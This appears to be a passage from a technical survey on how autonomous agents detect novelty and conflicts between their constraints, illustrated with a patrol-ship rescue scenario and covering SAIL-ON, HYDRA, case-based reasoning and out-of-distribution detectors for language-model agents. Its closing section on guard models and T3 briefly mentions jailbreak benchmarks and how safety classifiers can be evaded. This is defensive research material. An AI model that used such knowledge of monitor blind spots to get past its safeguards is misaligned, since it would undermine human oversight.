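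This comparison resembles the prediction-error tests for transitions, but it can use facts that developers choose, such as "the merchant is safe", instead of a long list of measurements. In *Hierarchical Task Network planning in the Goal Lifecycle* (2026), developers write the expected effects into each action's definition, and the agent checks only those. This requires no changes to the planner and avoids alarms about trivial differences, but the agent cannot raise an alarm about an effect that nobody wrote down.

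Like the prediction-error tests, this comparison misses a conflict that arises while events go as planned. To detect it, the agent also has to compare the planned outcome with its duties.

*R-HTN* (2026) describes agents that make this comparison in advance. An agent has a task from its user and a set of restrictions, such as staying out of a red zone. The function δ(s) is true if state s breaks a restriction. If the agent follows plan π, it will be in state π_n(s) after n actions, so a future violation occurs when

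δ(π_n(s)) = True, for some n ≥ 1.

A more capable agent then looks for a different plan that reaches the goal without violating a restriction in the next n actions. If no such plan exists, its task conflicts with a restriction. Failing to find one is weaker evidence of a conflict, because the search may have been incomplete.

Whether the agent finds a conflict also depends on how far ahead it forecasts. Suppose the ship goes back to search for the sailor and will run out of fuel three hours later. An agent that forecasts only one hour ahead will not find the violation until the last hour, when the ship may have gone too far to return. Longer forecasts give earlier warnings, but their errors accumulate.

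### Similar dilemmas from the past

The final step of the procedure requires a store of resolutions, which an agent can build from past cases. *Case-Based Comparative Evaluation in TRUTH-TELLER* discusses comparing a current dilemma with past, hypothetical and textbook cases. McLaren and Ashley (1999) developed SIROCCO, a program that retrieves decided cases in engineering ethics and the codes that applied to them. SIROCCO is meant to help engineers and students analyse a new case, not to decide it alone. Jones and colleagues discuss McLaren's 2006 account of this approach as a way for agents to reuse the reasoning behind an earlier decision.

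The same method can test for novelty. The agent describes its situation, finds the most similar past conflict, and raises an alarm if the similarity is too low. This is in effect a distance-based OOD test on descriptions of dilemmas, and it has the same weakness as other such tests. Two cases may agree on 19 of 20 recorded facts and still call for different decisions because the remaining fact is whether the ship has seen the sailor. Jones and colleagues similarly criticise fixed similarity measures because they may miss subtle differences in context. McLaren and Ashley designed an experiment to test how sensitive SIROCCO's retrieval was to small variations in the description of a case.

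*A case-based methodology for computational support of professional ethics evaluation* describes a system that divides ethics opinions into structured components. Compared with a system that matched the text of the sections, it more often found the precedents that expert boards had cited, which is good evidence that structure improves retrieval. Recognising a novel conflict is a different task, however, because the agent must determine when none of the precedents is good enough.

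Jones and colleagues credit case-based reasoning with using different kinds of constraint and being able to express complex preferences, but they note that it does not maintain a predictive model of the situation. Goal reasoning, the wider field to which ARTUE belongs, has such a model but does not classify conflicts by their structure. Jones and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches and consider goal reasoning a suitable starting point. They found no earlier work that provides all seven types of knowledge an agent needs.

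### Four hard cases

An agent with an outdated model of the world can miss a conflict. In the sailor scenario, the ship has enough fuel for 40 nautical miles, which lets it go back 10 miles, return to where it started, and travel the 20 miles to port. If the sailor is 9 miles behind, the trip is 38 miles and a plan in the table satisfies every constraint, leaving aside the fuel needed for the search. But suppose growth on the hull has raised fuel consumption by 10%. The trip now takes as much fuel as 41.8 miles did before, so the ship cannot both rescue the sailor and reach port. The agent will not find this conflict because its forecast uses the old consumption figure.

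A statistical test that compares predicted with actual fuel consumption might raise an alarm before the sailor falls overboard, because the ship has been burning too much fuel for some time. But the memo about water cannons causes no such mismatch. The agent can still find the conflict between protecting two merchants, but its stored resolution is out of date. Storing the assumptions behind each resolution fixes this. If the resolution is valid only while the more valuable merchant cannot defend itself, the memo will make it lapse. Soar already withdraws proposals and preferences when their conditions no longer hold, so the rule only needs the right condition.

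An ambiguous constraint can produce a different table for each interpretation. Suppose the ship must return urgently, and the sailor is 12 miles behind and out of sight. If the duty of rescue begins with the alert, every course violates a constraint. If it begins when the ship sees the sailor, returning to port violates none. The agent could check both interpretations and raise an alarm when the results differ, but ten ambiguous constraints with two interpretations each produce 1,024 combinations. Turning a rule into a violation score does not remove the ambiguity, because someone must choose an interpretation to write the formula.

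Leaving a possible action off the list leads to a false alarm, as when the ship overlooks its drone. The alarm may still be useful if it prompts the agent to search for more options. Listing an action that is no longer possible is more dangerous. If the drone has broken down and the agent doesn't know, the table will include a satisfactory course that the agent can't take.

A confident policy may never produce an impasse. If training has taught the ship to turn for home, Soar will select that action because it is the only one the policy prefers. The constraint check must therefore run independently of the policy's confidence. Jones and colleagues describe a method by Banerjee and colleagues, dynamic model predictive shielding, that monitors a learned policy and plans a safe alternative when it predicts a violation. The method deals only with safety constraints and does not choose among unavoidable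 violations, but it is useful to follow its order and check the policy's intended course first. If that course violates nothing, there is no conflict and no need to examine others. This can save a lot of time, since there are nearly 10 million ways to visit one or more of ten merchants in some order.

Once the agent has seen the sailor, returning as planned would violate the duty of rescue, so the agent builds the full table and finds the conflict. It also finds a stored resolution, which is to turn for home. To recognise that this resolution is unacceptable, it needs a standard that does not come from the policy, such as an explicit rule against abandoning a person it has seen.

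### Errors that statistical tests could catch

Statistical tests can correct some errors in the table, mainly those that leave a trace in the agent's measurements:

| Cause of the error | Effect on the constraint check | Could a statistical test help? |
|---|---|---|
| The ship or sea no longer behaves as predicted | Missed conflict or false alarm | Yes, if the prediction errors are large enough |
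| The agent misidentifies an unfamiliar object | Missed conflict or false alarm | Yes, if the object's image looks unusual |
| A memo makes a stored resolution obsolete | The agent treats a novel conflict as familiar | No, unless the detector takes messages into account |
| Developers omitted a constraint | Missed conflict | Only if the situation is also unusual |
| The agent misinterprets an ambiguous constraint | Missed conflict or false alarm | Only if the situation is also unusual |
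| The agent overlooks an action | False alarm | No |

The constraint check can in turn correct errors made by statistical tests. It raises no alarm about an orange sky if the ship can still satisfy every constraint, and it can find a conflict even when the boats and waters are familiar. It can also distinguish a sailor 9.9 miles behind the ship from one 10.1 miles behind, if the fuel forecast is accurate enough.

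Both methods fail when the same oversight affects the rules and the training. Suppose developers never considered what the ship should do once it has seen the sailor. They trained it to turn for home when fuel runs low, and they wrote the same instruction into its list of resolutions. A statistical test will show that the situation is familiar and the policy is confident. The constraint check will detect a conflict, but the list already contains an approved resolution for it, so the ship will leave the sailor behind.

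## Agents that detect, diagnose and adapt to change

An alarm does not correct the mistake that caused it. After an alarm about the extra 10% of fuel that the patrol ship burns because of growth on its hull, the agent's forecasts will still use the old rate of fuel use. If the agent works out what has changed and corrects the rate, its constraint check will show that it can go back only about 8.2 miles for a sailor, not 10. An agent that can repair its model of the world can therefore recognise conflicts it would otherwise miss.

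Researchers call the wider problem open-world AI. Holder, Langley and colleagues (2025), in *Introduction to open-world AI*, define it by sudden, unannounced changes that make an agent perform worse because its designers did not anticipate them or its training did not cover them. The agent has to recover by itself while operating, with little time and experience. Self-driving cars usually adapt more slowly, because developers collect data from many cars, retrain the software and send out a new version. Ordinary reinforcement learning is also too slow, because it typically needs millions of attempts.

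*A Domain-Independent Agent Architecture for Adaptive Operation in Evolving Open Worlds* (Mohan, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2023) divides the agent's task into three parts. The agent has a model D of its environment E. A novelty changes the environment from E to E′, and D no longer fits it.

- Detection means recognising that the environment has changed.
- Characterisation means working out the difference between E and E′ in terms of the elements of D.
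- Accommodation means changing D into a model D′ that fits E′.

A novelty in this sense is a lasting change rather than ordinary chance variation. If a search normally finds the sailor half the time, one failed search is not a novelty, but a lasting fall in the success rate to one in ten is.

Characterisation matters for the ship because different causes of high fuel consumption need different corrections. Growth on the hull increases the fuel used on every mile. A headwind increases fuel use in one direction and reduces it on the return trip. A leak wastes fuel even when the ship is not moving, so searching slowly to save fuel would be a mistake.

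### Tests with hidden changes

Much of the research on such agents comes from Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty (SAIL-ON), a programme run from 2019 to 2023 by DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. According to DARPA's *SAIL-ON* web page, the programme was needed because AI systems, despite mastering Go and chess, adapted poorly to the surprises troops face, such as an adversary's unexpected actions or unfamiliar terrain.

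According to Holder and colleagues, DARPA chose ten teams to build agents and six to evaluate them, and kept the two groups apart. The evaluators concealed their novelties from the designers, because changes are not truly unexpected when the same people design an agent and its test. Each agent also had to work in several domains. The domains included Angry Birds, CartPole, Minecraft, Monopoly and the shooting game Doom, as well as recognition tasks with images and human activities.

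The programme sorted novelties into eight types. Holder and colleagues illustrate them with chess, and the right-hand column gives a possible naval counterpart.

| Type | Example in chess | Naval counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | The board has more columns | An unknown kind of buoy appears |
| Agents | The opponent uses new openings | Pirates have faster boats |
| Actions | The opponent takes more time per move | Pirates attack without warning |
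| Relations | Rooks and bishops swap starting positions | Merchants sail closer together |
| Interactions | Capturing an opponent's piece also removes one of the agent's own | Pirate gangs coordinate their attacks |
| Environment | All pieces move forward one square every three turns | A new current pushes every vessel off course |
| Goals | A player has to capture one piece of each type to win | Pirates want hostages instead of cargo |
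| Events | Captured pieces return after a delay | A storm closes a port |

By the end of the programme, each agent had to handle all eight types in three domains and in a separate military one. No type covers a new order to the agent or a conflict between its orders. The definition of the "goals" type refers to the objectives of external agents, although its chess example would change what the agent itself has to do. Mohan and colleagues list a change in the agent's own purpose as a type of novelty, but none of their three test worlds contains one. Their "constraints" type refers to general laws such as gravity, not duties.

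A SAIL-ON trial is a series of separate games or episodes. It starts under normal conditions, and at some point the evaluators introduce a novelty without telling the agent. A good conventional agent goes through the same series as a baseline. The evaluators repeat the trial many times, introducing the novelty at different points.

Suppose a trial has 100 games and the change comes after game 30. If the agent raises its first alarm after five more games, the trial counts as correctly detected, with a delay of five. If it raises an alarm in game 20, the trial counts as a false positive, even if the agent raises another alarm after the change. The average delay includes only correctly detected trials, so an agent that detects only obvious changes can still have a short average delay.

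Two further measures concern recovery. Let P be performance, such as the share of games won. Novelty reaction performance compares the agent after the change with the baseline before it:

NRP = P_agent,after / P_baseline,before.

Performance task improvement compares the two agents after the change:

PTI = P_agent,after / (P_agent,after + P_baseline,after).

If the baseline won 80% of games before the change and 30% after it, and the agent wins 60% after it, then NRP is 0.75 and PTI is 0.67. The evaluators calculate both measures over all games after the change and over the first 10% of those games, and PTI also over the last 10%. A PTI of 0.5 means that the agent wins as often as the baseline after the change. A higher PTI doesn't prove that the agent adapted, because it may already have been the better player before the change. PTI also doesn't show how often the agent wins in absolute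 terms, so an agent that wins 2% of games when the baseline wins 1% also scores 0.67.

Holder and colleagues draw some unexpected lessons from the programme. Recovery did not depend directly on accurate detection, because the novelty did not affect how some agents worked. Characterising a novelty did not significantly help agents adapt to it. Hiding the novelties was essential, but it made the results hard for peer reviewers to verify.

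These lessons may not carry over to constraint conflicts. In a trial, the agent can try one adjustment after another over dozens of games, so it often doesn't need a correct diagnosis. A ship may meet a particular conflict only once, so it may have no chance to correct a wrong first decision. SAIL-ON also measures detection delay in whole games, whereas a pirate attack is over in 30 minutes.

### From a broken expectation to a repair

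HYDRA, an agent from Mohan and colleagues, plans with an explicit model of its environment. The model is written in PDDL+, a language that can describe actions, sudden events and continuous processes such as a bird's flight. Gravity and launch speed are separate elements of the model, so HYDRA can change one and keep the rest.

HYDRA can monitor three kinds of expectation. It can check whether it recognises every object, whether its plan unfolds as simulated, and whether it receives about as much reward as a neural network predicts. For the second check it computes an inconsistency score,

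C = (1/n) Σ_i γ^i ‖s_i − ŝ_i‖,

where s_i is the observed state at step i, ŝ_i is the state its model predicts, and n is the length of the sequence. The factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and gives less weight to later steps, where small errors have had time to accumulate. This resembles the prediction-error tests for transitions, but HYDRA compares a whole plan with its outcome.

The designers adapt the score to each domain. In Science Birds, a version of Angry Birds, the agent launches birds from a slingshot at pigs hidden in structures. The score adds 50 for each pig whose fate differs from the prediction, plus the difference between the predicted and actual height of the bird's flight. The threshold is 10. A change in gravity could then lead from expectation to repair as follows:

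1. The model assumes a gravity of 9.8. It predicts that a bird will rise 60 units and kill a pig.
2. Gravity is now 12, so the bird rises only 49 units and the pig survives. The score is 50 + 11 = 61.
3. HYDRA waits until the score has exceeded the threshold in more than three consecutive episodes, then declares a novelty.
4. It searches for a change to the model that would explain the result. With gravity at 10.8, the simulated bird rises 54.4 units and still kills the pig, for a score of 55.4. With gravity at 11.8, the bird rises 49.8 units and the pig survives, for a score of 0.8.
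5. This is below the threshold, so the search stops. HYDRA plans its next shots with gravity at 11.8.

The search could also have explained the change as a launch speed about 10% lower, which would produce the same curve because a bird's path depends on gravity divided by the square of its launch speed. Either repair would let HYDRA aim correctly, which helps explain why characterisation contributed so little in the programme. But with the launch-speed repair, HYDRA would still mispredict how blocks fall, since a slower slingshot does not affect them.

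HYDRA can change only the values its designers select, because searching over every element would take too long. The designers also set its thresholds by hand. Mohan and colleagues report that HYDRA adapts to some types of novelty after few interactions. They simplify the problem by assuming that each trial contains only one novelty, which arrives between episodes and then stays. They justify assuming a single novelty by analogy with machine faults. If two parts fail independently, each with a probability of 1%, both fail in only one case in 10,000. But changes that lead to conflicts are often not independent. Pirates may deliberately change their boats and tactics together, and a conflict may arise only when a new order coincides with an emergency.

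The architecture by Goel and colleagues also responds to failed predictions, and it runs deliberate experiments as well. It combines a symbolic planner with counterfactual reasoning, reinforcement learning and computer vision. The agent plans with operators such as "break the tree into logs". Each has a policy that carries it out and a description of the states in which it may start and should end, so a failure can be traced to a particular action.

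In their Minecraft-like world, the agent has to gather materials and make a pogo stick. It knows about traders, which exchange goods, and about a rival that competes for the same resources. Then an actor called a supplier appears. It looks unlike any actor the agent knows, so the agent can detect a novelty at once. But the agent can't tell from the supplier's appearance whether it now needs the supplier to get materials, would only save time by using it, or can ignore it. The agent has to try different interactions to find out. If it learns that the supplier provides a useful material, it adds this fact to its knowledge, and the planner can use the fact from then on.

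If a failed prediction hardly affects its task, the agent can finish the task first and investigate later. It may not even need to detect the novelty. In the example of the closed bridge, a marked detour may take the car straight onto the ferry, whereas a sign that only recommended the ferry would require the car to learn what a ferry is. Goel and colleagues report that their agents completed tasks efficiently despite concealed novelties that a separate team had devised.

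Experiments do little harm in a game, where the worst outcome is usually a lost round, but they are much harder to justify when duties conflict. An agent controlling a ship can't abandon a sailor just to find out how bad that is. Goel and colleagues also state that an agent's forms of representation strictly limit the novelties it can capture. An agent whose language can describe trees, trades and recipes but not obligations can't record a new duty, however much it explores.

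The WOW-agent, which Boult and colleagues built for the three-dimensional CartPole, relies on statistics. It chooses each push by simulating one or two steps ahead, while balls fly around and may knock the pole over. Its detector works in four stages:

1. The developers run 3,000 normal trials and record 64 measurements. Of these, 34 describe the initial layout, 9 describe motion, and 21 are errors in predicting the next state.
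2. For each measurement, they fit a curve called a Weibull distribution to the 100 most extreme values. Extreme-value theory shows that, under fairly general conditions, the extremes of large samples follow one of a few known shapes, even if the ordinary values do not follow a bell curve.
3. At each step of a new episode, the agent uses these curves to calculate how abnormal each measurement is and adds up the results.
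4. It compares the distribution of these sums over the episode with the normal distribution, and accumulates the evidence from one episode to the next. A single chance collision therefore does not trigger an alarm.

In one concealed novelty, the balls began to move towards the cart. The agent could then report that the balls had violated its expectations about velocity many times, while the cart and pole had not done so at all. Boult and colleagues tested four types of novelty, with 90 runs of each. They measured performance as the share of time the pole stayed up.

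| What changed | Runs with a correct alarm | WOW-agent's performance afterwards | Baseline's performance afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents, such as the number or size of balls | 100% | 0.74 | 0.60 |
| Actions, such as balls that attack | 100% | 0.47 | 0.48 |
| Relations | 3% | 0.87 | 0.72 |
| Interactions | 1% | 0.90 | 0.78 |

The detector raised no false alarms. A version that used bell curves instead raised the alarm too early in 28% of the runs with new agents and 23% of those with new actions, although it was faster when it was right.

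The results show that detection and performance may have little to do with each other. The WOW-agent detected every attack by the balls, after 8.6 episodes on average, but kept the pole up no longer than the baseline, which has no detector. Boult and colleagues explain that neither agent could get out of the way of fast balls. They suggest that the WOW-agent could start moving away from possible collisions sooner, but leave this to later work. The agent also has no repair step in which to use its diagnosis. Conversely, it had a PTI of about 0.55 for relations and interactions, even though it detected almost none of them, because its controller was better than the baseline's.

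The missed relations and interactions hardly affected the pole, so the misses were excusable by the standard of avoidable harm. The cause of the missed interactions is more worrying. The developers had expected "interaction" to mean contact between the balls and the cart. They pooled the data on all the balls and kept mainly the highest and lowest values, which they now suspect hid patterns between the balls. A ship that recorded only the fastest and slowest pirate boat could miss four simultaneous attacks for the same reason.

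The evaluators had also graded each novelty as easy, medium or hard, with smaller changes meant to be harder to detect. Among the new actions, the supposedly hard ones did the most damage and triggered alarms soonest, after 4.0 episodes compared with 15.3 for the easy ones. This fits another lesson that Holder and colleagues report, that there is no clear way to measure a task's difficulty in advance.

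### New rules of engagement

A military simulation came closer to a constraint conflict because aircraft had to destroy an enemy radar station without being shot down by surface-to-air missiles. *Novelty Accommodating Multi-Agent Planning in High Fidelity Simulated Open World* (Chao, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2024) adapted HYDRA to plan these missions. HYDRA fights a campaign of 20 battles, and a novelty enters at a random point. After each battle, it compares the final state with the one it planned.

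In one campaign, the range of the enemy's missiles increases. Chao and colleagues compare this to the Soviet air defences that shot down an American U-2 spy plane believed to be out of reach. HYDRA's model predicts that both aircraft will survive, but the missiles destroy them. Each loss adds 10 to the inconsistency score, bringing it to 20. The search finds that a missile range one grid cell longer would explain the losses, and in the next battle the aircraft take a different route. In a simplified simulator, adapting took one repair and about 74 seconds of computation. The aircraft then destroyed every target, although half the aircraft were still lost.

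HYDRA did much worse in a more realistic simulator with more chance and less complete information:

| What changed | Novelty detected | False alarms | Targets destroyed afterwards | Aircraft surviving afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A protected entity is near the target | 100% | 0% | 5% | 100% |
| Enemy missiles have a longer range | 100% | 22% | 9% | 64% |
| The target is harder to destroy | 100% | 17% | 64% | 93% |
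| Severe weather blocks part of the route | 94% | 0% | 71% | 100% |

After each of the last three changes, an agent without novelty detection destroyed no targets. HYDRA always detected the increase in missile range, but destroyed only 9% of targets after it. Before the change, HYDRA destroyed 78% of targets in the campaign with longer-range missiles and 83% in the one with tougher targets. Its false-alarm rates were 22% and 17%, the same as the shares of targets it failed to destroy, so it may have mistaken every ordinary failure for a change in the world.

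The mission requires the aircraft to destroy the target, but the protected entity, which they must not harm, is close enough for the same strike to hit it. These constraints conflict because the aircraft must either harm the entity or fail the mission. Chao and colleagues mention a real example of such a novelty, a US airstrike in Kabul that was aimed at terrorists and killed other people.

The experiment does not test whether HYDRA can recognise this conflict before acting. The agent attacks as usual, destroys the entity and learns of the loss from a news report after the battle. HYDRA then searches its list of targets for one where a protected entity nearby would explain the report. Chao and colleagues acknowledge that detection is no challenge here, even for the baseline. They had also decided in advance that the agent should abort the mission whenever a protected entity is too close,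 because they considered this the only viable outcome. HYDRA therefore destroyed the entity in 5% of battles after the novelty was introduced, compared with 100% for the baseline.

So the simulation contained a constraint conflict, but it was not novel by the definition used here, because the agent had a stored resolution that its designers considered adequate. HYDRA had to discover the position of the protected entity, but it did not have to work out that two of its orders were incompatible, or compare aborting with other options such as waiting or asking a commander. Chao and colleagues list a new no-fire zone among possible novelties, but the change they tested in that category was the tougher target. Their "goal" novelty was a new patrol area for enemy aircraft, so the agent's own goal stayed the same.

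Timing is another obstacle. HYDRA repairs its model after a battle, and Chao and colleagues leave adaptation during a mission to future work. Adapting afterwards is acceptable if the agent can learn from a loss, but recognition should prevent even the first loss in a conflict over a protected entity.

SAIL-ON's method could test conflicts directly. Evaluators could keep the physics unchanged and, partway through a campaign, add a concealed order that clashes with an older one only in some battles. Detection delay and false alarms would mean the same as before. The recovery measures would need more work, because someone would have to judge how well the agent resolved each clash.

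### When a novelty becomes familiar

An agent that operates for months needs to remember earlier novelties, both to interpret new evidence and to recognise old conditions when they return. In the aircraft simulation, memory helps HYDRA interpret evidence. When severe weather stops a mission, HYDRA can infer only that something went wrong along the route. A storm in any of several grid cells would explain the failure, so HYDRA marks one cell as dangerous and tries again. Without a record of past repairs, it could move its guess one cell forward after one battle and back again after the next. Chao and colleagues made it remember the sequence of repairs, and after three attempts it found a storm three cells from the start.

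Recognising old conditions is harder because learning something new can destroy earlier knowledge. Neural networks are prone to this problem, known as catastrophic forgetting. Holder and colleagues describe two common remedies. One limits changes to what the network has already learned, and the other mixes old examples with new ones during training. They consider more robust methods essential for agents that must respond quickly to sudden change.

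An explicit model can lose knowledge more simply, when the agent overwrites a number. If the ship replaces its old fuel consumption figure with the higher one and a dockyard then cleans the hull, the ship's forecasts will be too pessimistic. It may wrongly conclude that it cannot reach a sailor 9 miles behind, and so raise a false alarm about a conflict. The agent could switch back quickly if it kept both figures and recorded the conditions under which each held. The trials described above don't test this, because the novelty stays until the end.

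The agent also needs a rule for when to stop treating something as new. In people, the response to a novelty fades with repeated exposure. The theories and systems discussed so far imply different rules for an agent:

- In the theory by Boult and colleagues, a state that has entered the record of experience is no longer novel, so one encounter is enough.
- For Goel and colleagues, something is no longer novel once the agent can derive it from its knowledge.
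- In HYDRA, the alarm stops when the repaired model predicts events well enough.

These rules are all reasonable for gravity or a new trader, but none works for the sailor in sight. Suppose the ship leaves a sailor behind on its first such patrol, and the event enters its record. If the agent stores "turn for home when fuel is low" as the lesson, it can derive the same choice next time. Its model also predicts the outcome perfectly, because the ship reaches port as expected. Under every rule, the conflict is now familiar, even though the ship resolved it badly.

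A repair can also be wrong and still appear to work. In the simplified aircraft simulator, HYDRA responded to advanced enemy jets by assuming that the missiles on the ground had a longer range. The aircraft then stayed further from the missile site and happened to avoid the jets. The next plans succeeded, so nothing prompted the agent to correct its explanation. If the jets later patrolled elsewhere, the repaired model would not protect the aircraft. A human expert could find the error by inspecting the model, since HYDRA records each repair as an explicit change.

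An agent should treat a conflict as familiar only when it can recognise the situation and something other than its own repetition has confirmed the resolution. Until then, it can record what it did but should keep the case marked as unsettled. The drawback is that the agent will keep raising alarms about conflicts it has handled well but nobody has reviewed.

Recent work on software agents addresses part of this problem. *OpenSkill*, by Yan, Song and colleagues (2026), concerns agents that must keep learning after deployment when given only a task description, without successful examples or outside judgments of their work. The agent must build both its skills and its own checks from sources such as documentation. *When Successful Strategies Fail* (2026) also deals with novelty after deployment, for agents that work in a computer terminal.

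Checks from outside sources are better protection than past success because the agent's own mistakes did not produce them. For a technical task, the documentation may show whether a command is correct. The ship's nearest equivalents are its standing orders and the law of the sea, which protect the sailor only if they cover what a crewless ship should do when it has detected a person in the water and is running out of fuel.

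## Language-model agents

A language model is a neural network that continues text by reading a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigning a probability to every possible next token. A language-model agent is a program that shows the model a transcript of its instructions and events so far, carries out the action the model writes, adds the result to the transcript and repeats. Suppose such an agent commands the patrol ship. It receives orders, radar contacts and distress calls as text, and its policy is the model together with the instructions in the transcript.

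It is hard to say what lies outside a language-model agent's training distribution. Developers train language models on much of the web, and Shaheen and Mendelson (2026), in *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions*, note that such broad training has blurred the boundary between familiar and unfamiliar text. The web has many stories about pirates and rescues at sea, so a message about a sailor overboard resembles a lot of training text, but that doesn't show that the model will weigh the rescue properly against an order to return. A model may also handle a request well even if nobody has written one like it before.

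Researchers therefore compare new text with something narrower:

| Reference | What an alarm indicates | What the detector can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning data | The text is unlike the text that developers used to specialise the model | Mistakes on text of the usual kind |
| Approved uses | The request is unlike those the agent is meant to handle | Clashes between two approved requests |
| Successful past runs | The agent is behaving differently from when it succeeded | Bad habits that the successful runs share |

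### Fine-tuning data

Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller collection of text, such as a navy's signals and patrol reports. Developers then have two models, the original base model and the fine-tuned one, and can use the pair as a detector. The score is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio:

u(x) = log p_base(x) − log p_tuned(x).

Fine-tuning raises the probability of text that resembles the fine-tuning data, so that text gets a low score. Other text gets a higher score because its probability rises only slightly or falls.

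Suppose the tuned model gives a patrol report full of rare ship names a log-likelihood of −45 and a cake recipe −44. On this measure alone, the report is slightly stranger than the recipe. The base model gives the report −60 and the recipe −42. Subtracting the tuned model's log-likelihood from the base model's gives the report a score of −15 and the recipe a score of 2. The rare names make the report less probable under both models, so their effect largely cancels out.

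The ratio also supplies an estimate of how probable an input is among unfamiliar inputs, which earlier likelihood tests lacked. A base model can provide this estimate because it has learned from many kinds of text. Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) object in *Trust The Typical* that running two models takes too much computation and that the method assumes the base model covers every anomaly.

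Shaheen and Mendelson regard the likelihood ratio as the state of the art and compared it with a detector of their own, which examines what happens inside the model. It relies on sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that translate the activity at one layer of a language model into thousands of features. Only a few features are active at a time, and people can often tell what each one represents, such as "company takeovers". The detector works as follows:

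1. It runs a text through the language model and translates the activity at each layer into features.
2. It averages each feature over all tokens, discards features that are active in almost any text, and keeps the ten strongest at each layer.
3. From approved texts, it learns how often feature i at one layer accompanies feature j at the next. This gives a probability p(j | i).
4. It scores a new text by the average of −log p(j | i) over all pairs of active features in neighbouring layers.

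The transitions carry information that the features alone do not. A simpler version that only checked whether approved texts had produced the same features had an average AUROC of 0.845. Checking pairs of features from neighbouring layers raised this to 0.916, and checking sequences of three layers did not improve it further.

Which method is better depends on how close the unfamiliar text is to the approved text. The table gives the AUROC for Gemma-2 2B, a small open model from Google:

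| Approved text | Unfamiliar text | Likelihood ratio | Feature transitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroup posts | Film reviews | 0.998 | 0.917 |
| Five kinds of request | Two other kinds | 0.975 | 0.970 |
| One news topic | Three other news topics (average of four tests) | 0.765 | 0.920 |
| 150 kinds of request | Requests of none of these kinds | 0.866 | 0.739 |

With a larger model, Gemma-2 9B, the feature method's AUROC fell to 0.853 on the news topics and rose to 0.836 on the 150 kinds of request. The likelihood ratio is hard to outperform when the unfamiliar text comes from an entirely different source, but neither method reliably detects small differences in subject.

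Some of the apparent misses were reasonable. After learning from business news, the feature method accepted a technology article about a computer maker's quarterly loss. The benchmark counted this as an error because the evaluators had filed the article under another heading. But the active transitions led from company takeovers to financial reporting, which an agent for business news should be able to handle. A developer can tell this kind of miss from a serious one by looking at the transitions, but not from a single likelihood score.

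Shaheen and Mendelson attribute the poor result on the 150 kinds of request to coarse features. Many requests activate overlapping sets of features, so the boundary between approved and other requests disappears. They consider this a basic limitation whenever the tasks are more finely divided than the features. The limitation probably applies to constraint conflicts. "Sailor 9.9 miles astern" and "sailor 10.1 miles astern" would activate practically the same features, although only the second describes a conflict.

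### Details lost in an average

Many detectors for text average over all tokens before they compute a score, which can hide differences between familiar and unfamiliar texts. *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which each text has two tokens, each represented by a point in a plane. In familiar texts, one token lies near (1, 1) and the other near (−1, −1). In unfamiliar texts, the tokens lie near (−1, 1) and (1, −1). Every text averages to roughly (0, 0), so no test on the averages can separate the two groups.

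Their remedy is to learn which tokens deserve attention. For a direction w, the detector replaces the plain average of the token vectors z_s with a weighted one:

z̄ = Σ_s a_s z_s, where a_s = exp(β z_s·w) / Σ_r exp(β z_r·w).

The constant β controls how strongly the weights favour tokens that point in the direction w. The method then compares w·z̄ with the corresponding value for the whole training collection and sums the squared differences over several learned directions. With β = 0, every token has the same weight, and the method can reduce to the Mahalanobis distance between averages.

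With w = (1, 1) and a large β, nearly all the weight in a familiar text goes to the token at (1, 1), so w·z̄ is about 2. In an unfamiliar text, both tokens give w·z_s = 0, so w·z̄ is 0. The squared difference from the training value is about 4 for the unfamiliar text and 0 for the familiar one.

Hofmann and colleagues tested the method on a model that summarises news articles. Such models can fail without signalling an error. In earlier work they cite, a summariser trained on BBC articles often responded to CNN articles with the sentence "All images are copyrighted". With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar texts, a Mahalanobis detector that used plain averages missed 39.7% of unfamiliar texts, averaged over four collections. The best earlier method missed 27.8% and AP-OOD missed 4.7%. For a model that translates from English to French, the miss rate fell only from 77.1% to 70.4%.

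Averaging over tokens is likely to hide conflicts more often for agents, because their transcripts are long and mostly routine. If an order that creates a conflict takes up 20 of 2,000 tokens, it contributes 1% of a plain average. Shaheen and Mendelson's feature method also averages over tokens, although they found this more stable than using the last token alone. Weighting the tokens can help an unusual order stand out, but it doesn't help when the order is worded like many earlier ones and conflicts with something on another page.

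### Approved uses

Companies often protect language models with a guard model, a classifier that learns to recognise harmful requests from examples. Ganguly and colleagues argue that this favours attackers, who only need to find a kind of request that the examples don't cover. Their detector, T3, learns only from acceptable requests and treats anything that departs from them as a possible threat.

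T3 works with embeddings, lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together. In a collection of 10,000 safe texts, the embeddings formed a hollow shell around their mean. Distance from the mean alone separated safe texts from toxic ones with an AUROC of 0.733. The Mahalanobis distance, which takes account of the shell's shape, raised this to 0.944. T3 goes further by examining the neighbourhood of each request:

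1. Three separate networks each turn the request into an embedding.
2. Around every safe example, T3 draws a ball that just reaches the example's k-th nearest neighbour. It records whether the new request falls inside any ball, and how many balls contain it.
3. It also draws a ball around the new request, using the other requests under test as neighbours, and records whether the ball contains safe examples and how many.
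4. This gives four measurements per network, or twelve in all. A statistical model trained on the measurements of safe requests determines how unusual the combination is.

The researchers trained T3 on about 40,000 ordinary instructions and questions. They set its threshold to catch 95% of harmful texts and counted the share of safe texts that also raised an alarm, so these percentages are false alarms, whereas those for AP-OOD are misses. Each range covers two versions of T3:

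| Harmful texts | False alarms |
|---|---|
| OffensEval (offensive language) | 2.0–2.5% |
| AdvBench (direct harmful requests) | 15.8–17.3% |
| JailbreakBench (attempts to get around safety training) | 45.4–53.6% |
| HarmBench (harmful requests of many kinds) | 58.5–67.0% |

T3's improvement on OffensEval is very large, since the best guard model in the comparison had a false-alarm rate of 53% there. But the safe texts came from collections of instructions, and the offensive texts did not. T3 may partly have learned to distinguish insults and social-media language from polite instructions, which is easier than distinguishing harmful texts from harmless ones. The HarmBench results fit this explanation, because a harmful request can be phrased exactly like a harmless one. A version of the guard model LlamaGuard that outputs confidence scores had a false-alarm rate of only 36% on HarmBench.

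T3 is also fast, which makes it useful for agents. Ganguly and colleagues built it into a program that runs language models and checked the text every 20 tokens as the model wrote, which added less than 6% to the running time. An agent's software could therefore block a strange command before carrying it out.

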